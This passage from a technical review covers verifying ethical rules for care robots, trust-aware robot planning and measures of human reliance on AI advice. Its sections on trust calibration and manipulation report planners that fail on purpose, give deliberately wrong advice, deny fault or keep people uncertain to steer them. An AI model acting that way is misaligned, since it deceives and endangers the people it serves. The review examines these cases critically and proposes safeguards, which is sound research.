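| Unresponsive | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes | Call blocked |

The omission is only in one sentence of a paper, but a programmer who worked from that sentence would build a robot that leaves an unconscious user without help, the fault R3′ was meant to fix. Verification would catch this only if the team checked the robot against the repaired rule. Calinescu and colleagues' verification example uses the original R3, which the faulty guardrail satisfies. A sensible precaution is to keep a test for every fault the team has repaired, in this case an unresponsive person on the floor, and to run them all on each new version.

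Enforcing rules on a running robot is feasible. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a robot that supports diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. Under one rule, when a patient stops exercising, the robot normally shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages them instead, or asks what they would like to do if it has already encouraged them. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

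In 750 simulated cases with randomly chosen conditions, the software selected the correct response every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The researchers supplied the conditions directly, bypassing the robot's perception, so the result is evidence that the software handles the rules correctly, but not that the robot can tell a tired patient from an injured one.

### Reading a counterexample

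In the last stage, engineers describe the robot's control software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot behaviour. A tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP. FDR then checks whether the design can do anything a rule forbids, and returns a counterexample if it can.

Calinescu and colleagues give a counterexample for a version of ALMI whose engineers had mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The robot announces a meal, one minute passes, and it goes to fetch ingredients. The user then falls. The rest of the sequence is:

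1. Three tocks pass, each standing for one minute.
2. The robot abandons its errand.
3. Two more tocks pass.
4. The robot establishes that the user assents and calls for support.

The robot calls five minutes after the fall, which violates R3's four-minute limit. Because the user assents, the late call would also violate R3′. Engineers can use the sequence to find the cause of the delay. If the robot had dropped the errand immediately and the other steps had taken the same time, it would have called after two minutes.

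Other tools can generate code from a verified RoboChart model, which makes mistakes like the one in the guardrail less likely. But if the real robot takes longer to recognise a fall than the model assumes, it can miss the deadline even though the design passed verification.

### How well the checkers work

Feng and colleagues evaluated LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including ALMI, a dressing robot and a hospital triage system. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in small teams and reviewed them by hand. LEGOS-SLEEC then analysed each set of rules in under a minute.

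| Problem | Number the teams accepted as genuine |
|---|---|
| Conflict that arises only in particular situations | 20 |
| Redundant rule | 8 |
| Over-restrictive rules | 2 |
| Concern that the rules did not prevent | 38 |

These figures add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62, and a later paper on the tool reports 40 for what appears to be the same 233 rules. The teams also dismissed six concerns as spurious. Whichever total is right, the tool found problems that remained after a manual review. Most were gaps in the rules, and 60% of the teams' changes added a rule. Some concerns also needed an ethical judgment; one team had to decide whether it was bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health.

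The eight stakeholders co-authored the paper but did not develop the tool. The study had no comparison group working without the tool, and it can't show how many problems the tool missed. By design, the tool finds only some of the conflicts that depend on the situation.

The tool's reports also have to make sense to people who don't program. For *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) gave a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer old and new versions of the tool. The old version listed the value of every measure at every moment, and the new one showed only those relevant to the problem. All four resolved both conflicts and gaps faster with the new version. However, the new version also completed code automatically, and each person worked on different systems with the two versions, so the shorter reports may account for only part of the gain.

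The evidence for SLEEC-TK is a demonstration on two systems, the firefighting drone and a dressing robot. None of these evaluations measured whether a robot that follows such rules treats patients better.

### Terms such as "highly distressed"

Some norms depend on words that have no sharp boundary. In a well-known SLEEC rule, a care robot opens the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, it keeps them closed and explains why. But if the user is also highly distressed, it opens them anyway. The rule balances privacy against the user's wishes and health, but the robot needs some way to decide whether the user is undressed or highly distressed.

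*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. To define when someone is dressed, the user gives each type of garment a score and sets a threshold. If a shirt scores 0.4, trousers score 0.5 and the threshold is 0.8, someone wearing both scores 0.9 and counts as dressed, while someone wearing only a sock and a hat scores 0.23 and does not. The paper also replaces "unless" with a chain of if-then-else conditions, because logicians disagree about what the word means.

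The distress score depends on age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each measurement belongs to categories such as "medium" or "high" to some degree, and each combination of categories points to low, medium or high distress, with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The robot then takes a weighted average:

*D* = Σ *dᵢwᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *dᵢ* is the distress value for combination *i*, and *wᵢ* is the smallest of its four degrees of membership. In the paper's example, *D* is 0.635, above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

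The method makes the boundary explicit but doesn't remove it. Suppose medium distress has a weight of 0.7 and high distress 0.3. Then *D* is 0.59, and the curtains stay closed. If the weights shift to 0.6 and 0.4, *D* rises to 0.62, and the robot opens the curtains, exposing an undressed person to the street. A small change in pulse could be enough to shift the weights this much.

The choice of measurements is a bigger problem. For a 40-year-old, Assadi and Inverardi classify a heart rate of 90 to 153 as medium and one above 180 as high. These figures match common exercise guidance, where 180 is the estimated maximum at that age and 90 to 153 is the target range. Someone sitting still with a pulse of 130 could be panicking but would count as medium. Someone with a fever could score as distressed while feeling calm. Assadi and Inverardi did not test the score on users, and they derived the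 threshold of 0.6 from the shape of the curves in their example. Designers would need to compare such a score with what users and their carers report before a robot used it.

### Who decides, and when the list is complete

The rules depend on who helps write them. De Sanctis and colleagues asked outside experts to review a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. One expert argued that the rule reflects a legal requirement, while two others thought it protects the patient's autonomy. The researchers adopted the legal interpretation. The robot behaves the same either way, but the choice could matter if a team later settles a conflict by ranking legal duties above autonomy.

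Calinescu and colleagues accept that stakeholders may never agree and call for better methods of negotiating which values take priority. They regard cancelling a project over such a disagreement as a positive outcome, because it keeps an agent that could violate norms out of use. Cancelling is a reasonable default for an untested robot, but it can leave someone who lives alone with nobody to notice a fall.

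Stakeholders can leave some choices to individual users, because the rule language allows constants whose value depends on the user's preferences. Each person could choose the length of the ban in R3′, for example. But some preferences will emerge only once the robot is in use, and Calinescu and colleagues say that adapting the rules at that point without losing the guarantees is an unsolved problem.

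Even a group that agrees on every rule can't be sure it has enough of them. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that behaviour people find obviously reasonable is very hard to write down as requirements. The insufficiency check helps only with concerns somebody has thought to state. For example, a user might fall, refuse help, and lose consciousness 20 seconds later. In the formal semantics, R3′ reads its measures when the fall occurs, so the ban stays in force for the full minute. After that, the robot need not ask again or call unless it registers a new fall. LEGOS-SLEEC could expose this gap, but only if someone described the situation first.

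Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge, quoting Alan Turing, that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they call for formal criteria for when to stop adding rules. De Sanctis and colleagues also acknowledge that their nine rules may miss ethically relevant situations. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives the rules a precise logical form but still calls an ethical review of the whole system essential. The checkers are therefore most useful for finding mistakes in the norms a group has written down, and the group still needs other ways to find norms it has missed.

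### Whether a robot can sense assent

R3′ works only if the robot can tell whether a person on the floor is responsive and whether they agree to a call. The formal semantics treats both as measures that are always immediately available. In practice, the robot has to ask, wait, and interpret the reply. Any estimate of how reliable this exchange is rests on assumptions about the person as well as the robot, as do the response rates in the medication routine.

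If the robot mistakes a voice on the television for the user's reply, it may treat an unconscious person as someone who has refused help. It must then wait a minute, and no rule requires it to call afterwards. If a user with poor hearing doesn't answer, the robot may treat them as unresponsive and call for help they would have refused. An unwanted call is usually less harmful than a missing one, so designers should generally have the robot treat an unclear reply as no reply. But a user who gets several unwanted calls may switch the robot off, which leaves them without help in an emergency.

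Hearing a clear "no" may not be enough either. ALMI's users have mild cognitive impairments, and someone confused after a fall may refuse without understanding the question. R3′ doesn't measure whether the user understands. A team could add such a measure, but judging whether a person understands a decision is difficult even for clinicians.

Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that inferring a user's intent takes advanced hardware and software, which can be prohibitively expensive. They suggest testing agents in detailed simulations, but say that linking such simulations to the rules needs further research. They also point out that a robot updates its sensor readings many times a second, whereas a person's consent can remain valid for days or weeks. Designers therefore have to specify how long consent lasts. Someone who agrees on Monday that the robot may always call for help after a fall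 shouldn't have to agree again when they fall on Thursday, but they need a way to change their mind in between.

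## Requirements on the person's trust

A home robot can ask whether a user wants it to call for help, but it can't as easily find out whether they trust it to lift them from a chair. People can't always put their trust into words, and asking before every lift would be tiresome. Yet trust affects what users do during the lift. A user who doubts the robot may grab the armrest halfway up, and one who trusts it too much may let go of everything else. Researchers have therefore built models in which the robot estimates trust from behaviour, and a few have written requirements about trust itself.

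### Trust as a hidden state

These models are usually partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which describe planning when part of the state is hidden. A trust POMDP contains:

- the visible situation, such as where the robot and the user are, and a hidden trust level θ
- the robot's possible actions
- the observations it can make, such as whether the user intervenes, with their probabilities at each trust level
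- the probability that trust moves from one level to another after a success, a failure or an intervention
- usually a reward, whose expected total the planner maximises.

Since the robot can't observe θ, it keeps a belief b, which gives a probability for each trust level. After the person takes action a and the attempt has outcome e, the new belief is

b′(θ′) = Σ p(θ′ | θ, e) p(a | θ) b(θ) / Σ p(a | θ) b(θ)

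where both sums run over the old trust levels θ. The robot first gives more weight to the levels at which the person's action was likely. It then allows for the effect of the outcome on trust.

Suppose the robot carries a cup of hot tea, and the user can either let it continue or take the cup. The numbers in this example are invented. Each time the robot succeeds, the user's trust rises from low to medium, or from medium to high, with probability 0.3.

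| Trust | Belief at the start | Chance that the user lets the robot continue | Belief after the user does so | Belief after the robot succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The first step gives a belief in high trust of 0.3 × 0.9 / 0.57 = 0.47, where 0.57 is the overall chance that the user lets the robot continue. The success then adds 0.3 × 0.42, which brings the belief to 0.60. If the user had taken the cup instead, the belief would have dropped to 0.07.

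### Clearing a table

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) used such a model to plan how a robot arm and a person should clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves.

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
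|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes the object | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers fitted the model to data from 222 online participants, who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures. Failures reduced trust more when it had been high.

In the model, the person's trust determines p, the probability they assign to the robot succeeding. The expected reward from letting it continue is then v = p × (reward for success) + (1 − p) × (reward for failure), and the person lets it continue with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). For the glass, v = 12p − 9, so the person will probably intervene unless p exceeds 0.75. For a bottle, v = p, so they will probably let the robot continue however little they trust it. At p = 0.6, the person lets the robot continue 65% of the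 time with a bottle but only 14% of the time with the glass. At p = 0.9, they let it continue with the glass 86% of the time.

A planner using this model moves the bottles first, to build trust, and leaves the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a planner that ignored trust and started with the glass, which carried the highest reward. The robot never failed in these experiments, so every intervention lost the team points. Among 201 online participants, people intervened 31% less often on the glass and 54% less often on the can when the robot used the trust model. With a real robot and 20 participants, the reductions were 71% and 100%. Teams scored significantly higher with the trust model in both experiments.

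However, average trust did not differ significantly between the two planners. The benefit came from attempting the glass at a better moment. The evidence that trust explains people's choices is also modest. A model with trust fitted the data only slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), even though it had twice as many coefficients for predicting interventions.

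### Trust inside the specification

For Chen and colleagues' planner, trust matters only because it affects the score. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, made it part of what the system has to achieve. Their example is a self-driving car whose driver can take over. The car must visit intersections G, J and L in that order, the driver's trust must not fall too low on the way, and it must probably be high on arrival. With U for "until" and F for "eventually", they write:

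(¬LowTrust) U F(atG ∧ F(atJ ∧ F(atL ∧ HighTrust)))

HighTrust holds when the car's belief gives a total probability above 0.5 to the top two of seven trust levels. The requirement therefore concerns the car's estimate of the driver's trust, and a car with a poor model of its driver could meet it even if the driver was alarmed.

The condition on low trust has no effect as printed. LowTrust holds when 1 − b(1) < 0, where b(1) is the probability of the lowest trust level. That would require a probability above 1, so LowTrust is never true and its negation is always true. Correcting the threshold would still leave the condition without effect, because "p until eventually q" means the same as "eventually q". If q will happen later, "eventually q" is already true, so p need not hold for even one step.

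A version that does restrict trust would define LowTrust as, say, b(1) > 0.2 and repeat the condition at each stage:

¬LowTrust U (atG ∧ (¬LowTrust U (atJ ∧ (¬LowTrust U (atL ∧ HighTrust)))))

To find the best policy, Yu and colleagues translate the formula into an automaton that records progress. For this route it works like a checklist: G outstanding, J outstanding, L with high trust outstanding, done. The planner tracks the car's position, its belief about trust and its place on the checklist together. Satisfying the formula then amounts to reaching "done", so the planner only has to solve a reachability problem:

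maximum probability of satisfying the formula = maximum probability of reaching "done"

There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the algorithm can't examine them all. It calculates an upper and a lower bound on this probability and tightens them until they are at most 0.01 apart.

Anyone reusing the method should also check the belief update. The printed equation averages over every observation the car might have made, instead of using the one it made. In the tea example, if taking the cup leaves trust unchanged and the robot never spills, that equation gives beliefs of 0.28, 0.35 and 0.37 whether or not the user takes the cup, so the robot would learn nothing from the user's behaviour. This may be a misprint, since other definitions in the paper make the change in belief depend on the observation.

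The researchers tested two such specifications with 21 people in a driving simulator. The car met pedestrians, obstacles and oncoming trucks, and the drivers recorded their trust with buttons on the steering wheel. The computed probabilities of satisfying the specifications were 0.836 and 0.729. Of the 21 drives, 18 (0.857) satisfied the first specification and 17 (0.810) satisfied the second. These results are consistent with the model but test it only weakly, because 18 successes in 21 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.64 to 0.97.

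Yu and colleagues also report success rates of 0.85 for routes planned to account for trust and 0.775 for the shortest routes. The first rate doesn't match their counts, since 35 of 42 is 0.833. The two rates would fit 34 and 31 successes in 40 drives each, a difference of three successes. Average trust was 4.60 on the routes that accounted for trust and 4.39 on the shortest routes.

All of this concerns driving rather than care. A patient who loses confidence halfway out of a chair cannot take over as a driver can. The formula also allows the planner to avoid whatever the car handles badly, in which case the driver would finish the trip with high trust but no experience of the car's weaknesses.

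### Ability and willingness

A person can doubt whether an agent is able to do something or whether it will do it, and a single trust level does not distinguish the two doubts. For example, a patient may know that the robot can call a nurse but suspect that it will try to talk them out of it. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, define a logic with separate operators for competence trust (the trusted agent is able to do the task) and disposition trust (the trusted agent is willing to do it).

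They illustrate it with an investment game. Alice can give her 10 dollars to Bob, who has 5 and can turn the total into 40. He then either shares the money equally or keeps it all. One of their formulas is

𝔹(Bob, ≥ 0.7) 𝔻𝕋(Alice, Bob, ≥ 0.5) F share

The formula means that Bob believes, with probability at least 0.7, that Alice's trust in his willingness to share at some point is at least 0.5. If Bob were a robot and Alice a patient, a formula of the same form could express what the robot must believe about the patient's trust before it acts.

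The two kinds of trust can differ widely. Suppose Alice has invested and thinks Bob is equally likely to be an "investor", who will share, or an "opportunist", who won't. Her competence trust is 1, because Bob is able to share in either case, but her disposition trust is 0.5. She believes he will share with a probability of only 3/8, because she also thinks that an investor shares only three times in four. This last doubt doesn't affect her disposition trust, because the logic calculates that from the intentions Bob could really form, which Alice can't see. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic and describe an alternative based on her own expectations.

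Checking whether a system satisfies a formula in this logic is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can answer every such question. Beliefs depend on the whole history of an interaction, and that history can grow without limit. The researchers identify three restricted versions for which algorithms exist:

- Formulas that look only a fixed number of steps ahead take at most exponential time.
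- Formulas with "always" and "until" need only a polynomial amount of memory, provided they describe one agent's beliefs, don't nest one belief inside another, and meet several other conditions.
- One narrow pattern takes polynomial time. It requires that whenever a lasting fact becomes true, an agent will with a given probability come to be certain of it.

The formula about Bob falls outside all three because it nests one person's trust inside another's belief and sets no time limit. In care, though, a time limit is often reasonable. A designer can ask whether, within the next ten exchanges, a patient will trust the robot to call a nurse, and rely on monitoring after that.

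### High trust or calibrated trust

A requirement that trust be high rewards persuasion. A soothing voice may satisfy it as well as a better gripper would, and is cheaper to build. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) notes that researchers in human factors have studied calibrated trust since the 1980s as a way to avoid both misuse and disuse. For a task k, let C be the probability that the agent succeeds and T the probability that the person expects. The two requirements are then:

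High trust: G (T ≥ h)

Calibrated trust: G (|T − C| ≤ ε)

With h = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, an agent can meet both the high-trust and calibration requirements only if C is at least 0.7. Suppose the walking robot steadies a user on a level floor 98% of the time but catches only 30% of falls, and the user expects it to succeed 90% of the time at each task. The high-trust requirement holds for both tasks because 90% is above h. Calibration holds for steadying but fails for catching, where the user's expectation is 60 percentage points too high. A user who believes the robot will catch them may attempt the stairs.

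Chen and colleagues found a similar conflict when they simulated a robot that drops the glass nine times in ten. Letting it try scores 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person should step in. The researchers also let the robot fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3. Under the best-scoring policy, the robot reaches for the can first to see how much the person trusts it. If the person doesn't intervene, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles so that the person will take over when it reaches for the glass. This policy averaged −1.36 points over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust.

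The deliberate failures that Chen and colleagues describe as calibration give the person a false impression of the robot's skill with bottles, which it can move reliably, in order to correct their impression of its skill with glasses. Failing on purpose is useful in the model because trust is represented as one number for the whole robot, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The arm also could not speak, and it would have had little reason to drop a bottle if it could have asked the person to take the glass.

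*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) studied a hospital task in which aiming to keep trust high favors a worse result. Online participants counted medicines and decided whether to let a simulated robot deliver them on its own or steer it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time on its own, and after each failure it gave one of four kinds of message. The researchers fitted a model with two trust levels to data from 16 people.

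| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

A planner designed to keep trust high would have the robot deny fault. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault. The study had so few participants that the exact ranking of the messages is uncertain. However, the apology and one of the long explanations also promised that the fault would not recur. The success rate stayed at 75%, so any trust those promises restored was unearned.

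High trust also lowered the participants' expected scores. A successful delivery by the robot on its own earned 50 points, a failure lost 100, and steering it by hand earned 30. At a 75% success rate, sending the robot on its own earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, so somebody who knew that rate would have steered every delivery, leaving time and effort aside. According to the fitted model, people with high trust sent the robot on its own for all the single-room deliveries and 91% of the others.

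People's trust in plans written by language models also does not always increase with how accurately they judge those plans. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found that explanations helped people to judge plans more accurately but barely changed their trust. Letting the model refine its plans may have increased people's trust but did not improve their accuracy. The researchers warn that developers who tune models on people's ratings could foster overtrust, even unintentionally.

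Trust-building still has a legitimate use, because low trust can perpetuate itself. In the delivery model, a person with low trust who steers the robot stays at low trust with probability 1, since they never see it succeed. Yu and colleagues also observed that drivers whose trust had been low for a long time found it hard to regain. Starting with easy tasks gives such people real but limited evidence of the robot's ability, since success with a plastic bottle shows little about a wine glass. Moving the bottles first was harmless in Chen and colleagues' experiments because the robot could handle the glass. If it couldn't, the same sequence would create overtrust just before the riskiest step.

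### Planners that manipulate trust

Lowering a person's trust may also be useful to a planner when the person is not overtrusting. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scans buildings for threats and advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear. The person's expected trust is α/(α + β). Correct advice adds 10 to α, while wrong advice adds 20 to β because failures affect trust more than successes do.

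The robot used one of two models of how people act when they distrust it. Under the "disuse" model, distrustful people ignore the robot's advice and use their own judgement, and the best policy was to advise honestly. Under the "reverse psychology" model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends, so a thoroughly distrustful person is as easy to steer as a trusting one. When trust was near the middle under this second model, the best policy was sometimes to give wrong advice deliberately, because this was the quickest way to make the person predictable. The reward was the same in both cases, so the human model alone determined whether the robot was honest.

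Guo and colleagues countered this with a bonus for advice that proves correct, which shrinks as the mission goes on. When the person already trusted an accurate robot (initial trust of 0.67), the bonus lowered the average mission score only slightly, from −798 to −801. When initial trust was 0.33 and the person actually behaved contrarily, the score fell from −768 to −833, while final trust rose from 0.22 to 0.35. A designer has to accept that lower score to get an honest robot. The bonus also stops working at the last building, where the robot has nothing to gain from future trust.

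The same incentive can arise from a more ordinary habit, since people often work out what a robot is trying to do by assuming that it acts rationally. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows that a robot that models this assumption can exploit it to pursue its own objective more efficiently. In the paper's user study, this made the robot's behaviour more communicative and increased people's involvement, so the effect isn't always harmful.

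Recent work treats the trade-off as a setting that designers can adjust. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, designed a controller for a self-driving car that repeatedly has to merge in front of the same driver. Drivers who are sure that the car will give way tend to block it. The controller therefore minimises

β × (influence cost) + (1 − β) × (trust cost)

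where the influence cost is low when the driver can't tell whether the car will yield, and the trust cost is low when its behaviour is easy to predict. Thirty people drove against three versions, with 20 merges each. Median trust was 5 out of 7 for the version that considered only trust, 2 for the one that considered only influence, and 3 for one that switched between them. The switching version got drivers to give way about as well as the influence-only one.

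Mun and colleagues also simulated a car that was assertive but predictable, and it had no more influence than the car that considered only trust. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when unsure. Every version of the planner had to avoid trajectories with too high a collision risk, so an ordinary safety requirement would not rule out the manipulation. The paper mentions an assistive robot moving around a household as another setting for repeated encounters. There, the same method would keep a resident unsure whether the robot will stop for them. A calibration requirement that covered the task "gives way in the corridor" would forbid this.

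### Rewarding a match with competence

Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, reward the robot for giving people an accurate picture of its abilities. Their model represents what the person believes about each robot action as counts of successes and failures. At every step, the planner earns a bonus for the overlap between this belief and the robot's true chances. With only two outcomes, success and failure, the overlap is

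min(T, C) + min(1 − T, 1 − C) = 1 − |T − C|

The bonus is therefore largest when trust is perfectly calibrated, whether the person previously expected too much or too little.

The robot also has to learn what the person wants and what they can do, and it can easily confuse the two. If somebody never reaches for the top shelf, they may not want anything from it, or they may be unable to raise their arm. In the second case, a robot that assumes full ability will wrongly conclude that they don't want anything from the shelf. Lee and colleagues tested this in a shopping task where only the person knew the list. The person was not allowed to pick up a corrosive cleaning agent, and the robot couldn't pick up small sweets. The robot could hover over the sweets to show that it was unable to take them, which is more honest than failing on purpose.

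The study recruited 28 people and analysed data from 24. Those who worked with the new planner scored higher over the last three of five rounds (p = 0.002) and reported more trust at the end (p = 0.037), and their beliefs about the robot's abilities became more accurate. The comparison robot had neither the bonus nor any model of ability, so we can't tell from this study how much the bonus itself contributed.

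The method also assumes that the robot's estimates of its own success rates are accurate. If a diagnostic program has learned shortcuts and overestimates its accuracy at a new hospital, the same bonus would encourage it to make the clinician overestimate its accuracy too.

Calibration has another weakness as a requirement: an incompetent agent can satisfy it. If the robot succeeds 30% of the time and the user expects exactly that, the gap is zero. A specification should therefore require competence as well:

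G (C ≥ c ∧ |T − C| ≤ ε)

With c = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, trust can't fall below 0.85. High trust then follows from the other two conditions, so making it a separate goal for the planner adds nothing. If the robot can't reach c on a task, the specification should require the robot to decline and tell the user why.

Checking this on a running system is difficult because nobody can observe T or C directly. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates both and acts when they differ by more than a threshold. Over 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, they found several faults in their design. The estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task. Stricter thresholds for riskier settings did not produce the intended response to risk. The system responded to overtrust with explanations, although correcting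 the chatbot's output had narrowed the gap in all six cases where it was tried. Ding and colleagues conclude that the criterion should compare the underlying evidence instead of two summary scores.

Their estimate of trust also depends mostly on whether people adopt the chatbot's output, which is reliance. This is common. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts differ. Reliance needs its own measures, such as relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

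The same paper describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A close match between T and C doesn't establish this. A user might expect 90% because the robot has a friendly face, and the robot might happen to succeed 90% of the time. The difference would emerge only when a sensor failed and the user's trust stayed where it was. A requirement can cover this case by setting a deadline d for trust to catch up:

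G (ability changes → F≤d |T − C| ≤ ε)

Engineers can test this requirement by reducing the robot's ability under safe conditions and measuring how long people take to adjust their expectations. They can also help people adjust before the deadline. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends showing people who overtrust a robot the conditions under which it may fail, and showing people who undertrust it what it can do. It also proposes structured first sessions in which users experience the robot's limits before they use it alone. A user of the walking robot, for example, could stumble in a harness, with a therapist beside them, and feel how often the robot fails to catch them.

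## Measuring reliance, and how explanations change it

The easiest way to check a requirement on trust is to ask people how much they trust the agent, but their answers only partly predict their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares people's scores on a reliance questionnaire with how often they followed an AI's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

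Even if a trust questionnaire predicts behaviour perfectly, it does not show whether people follow the right advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) found that people with higher trust scores accepted correct advice more often, but also gave up more correct answers when the advice was wrong. A higher score can therefore accompany better or worse decisions. Behaviour can also change when the score barely changes. In the same study, people accepted more correct advice when it came with explanations, yet average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with explanations and 4.45 without. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar mismatch in a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke. Giving users information about an expert system made their confidence in its reliability more accurate,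 but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

### Counting the answers people change

Researchers can instead count how often people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Ten of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) took roughly this approach. However, this method counts a case as appropriate reliance even if the advice changed nothing, such as when a clinician correctly reads a scan as pneumonia and the program independently gives the same answer.

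Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for an answer before they see the advice and another one afterwards. They leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) from the rest:

RAIR = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the final answer is right / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

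RSR = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final answer is right / all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Somebody who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and somebody who ignores it has the reverse.

The procedure also alters the behaviour it measures. As Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge, people who have already worked out an answer may examine the advice more critically or cling to their first answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used this kind of procedure, so their results may not carry over to a clinic where the program shows its answer from the start.

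### The CORA study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied these measures to 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. They built CORA, a program that searches medical texts for relevant passages and uses a language model to answer from those passages and cite them. The study used Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

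Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions in total. They first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. Nobody told them whether CORA was right.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones. The published counts are enough to reconstruct every combination:

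| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Final answer | Decisions | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 | RAIR |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 | RAIR |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 | RSR |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 | RSR |
| Right | Right | Right | 467 | Neither |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Neither |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Neither |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 | Neither |

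RAIR was 110/171, or 64.3%, and RSR was 31/48, or 64.6%.

RSR covers only 17 of the 23 lost answers. In the other six, the physician had chosen the right answer, saw CORA agree, and then switched to a wrong one. Some of these switches may have been slips, and in others the physician may have begun to doubt the answer because the citations seemed weak. Six is a small share of the 473 cases in which CORA agreed with a correct first answer, but neither measure would detect such losses even if they were common.

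The study had no group that answered each question twice without CORA, so it can't separate the effect of CORA from the effect of a second look. In the table, though, no participant corrected a wrong first answer when CORA was also wrong, which hints that a second look alone had little effect.

### What an accuracy requirement rewards

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians who copied every one of its answers would have scored about five percentage points higher than the physicians in the study did.

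| Behaviour | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore CORA | 0% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Decide as the physicians did | 64.3% | 64.6% | 82.6% |
| Copy CORA every time | 100% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Give the right answer whenever either has it | 100% | 100% | 94.0% |

The physician and program together meet a requirement of 80% accuracy here, but they would meet it by a wider margin if the physician always copied the program's answers. A developer who had to raise their joint accuracy could do so by making CORA's answers more persuasive, including the wrong ones. A requirement on RSR alone has the opposite problem, because physicians can achieve a perfect RSR by ignoring the program.

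If nothing changes in the cases where person and AI initially agree, the pair does better than the AI alone only when

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

where IA is the number of cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong, and CA the number in which the person was wrong and the AI right. Schemmer and colleagues derived this condition by comparing what the person adds with what they throw away. In the CORA study the left side is 31 and the right side 61. Even physicians who resisted every wrong answer would have fallen short, because 48 is still less than 61. If RAIR and RSR were equal, both would have had to exceed about 81% to beat CORA, allowing for the six answers lost after agreement.

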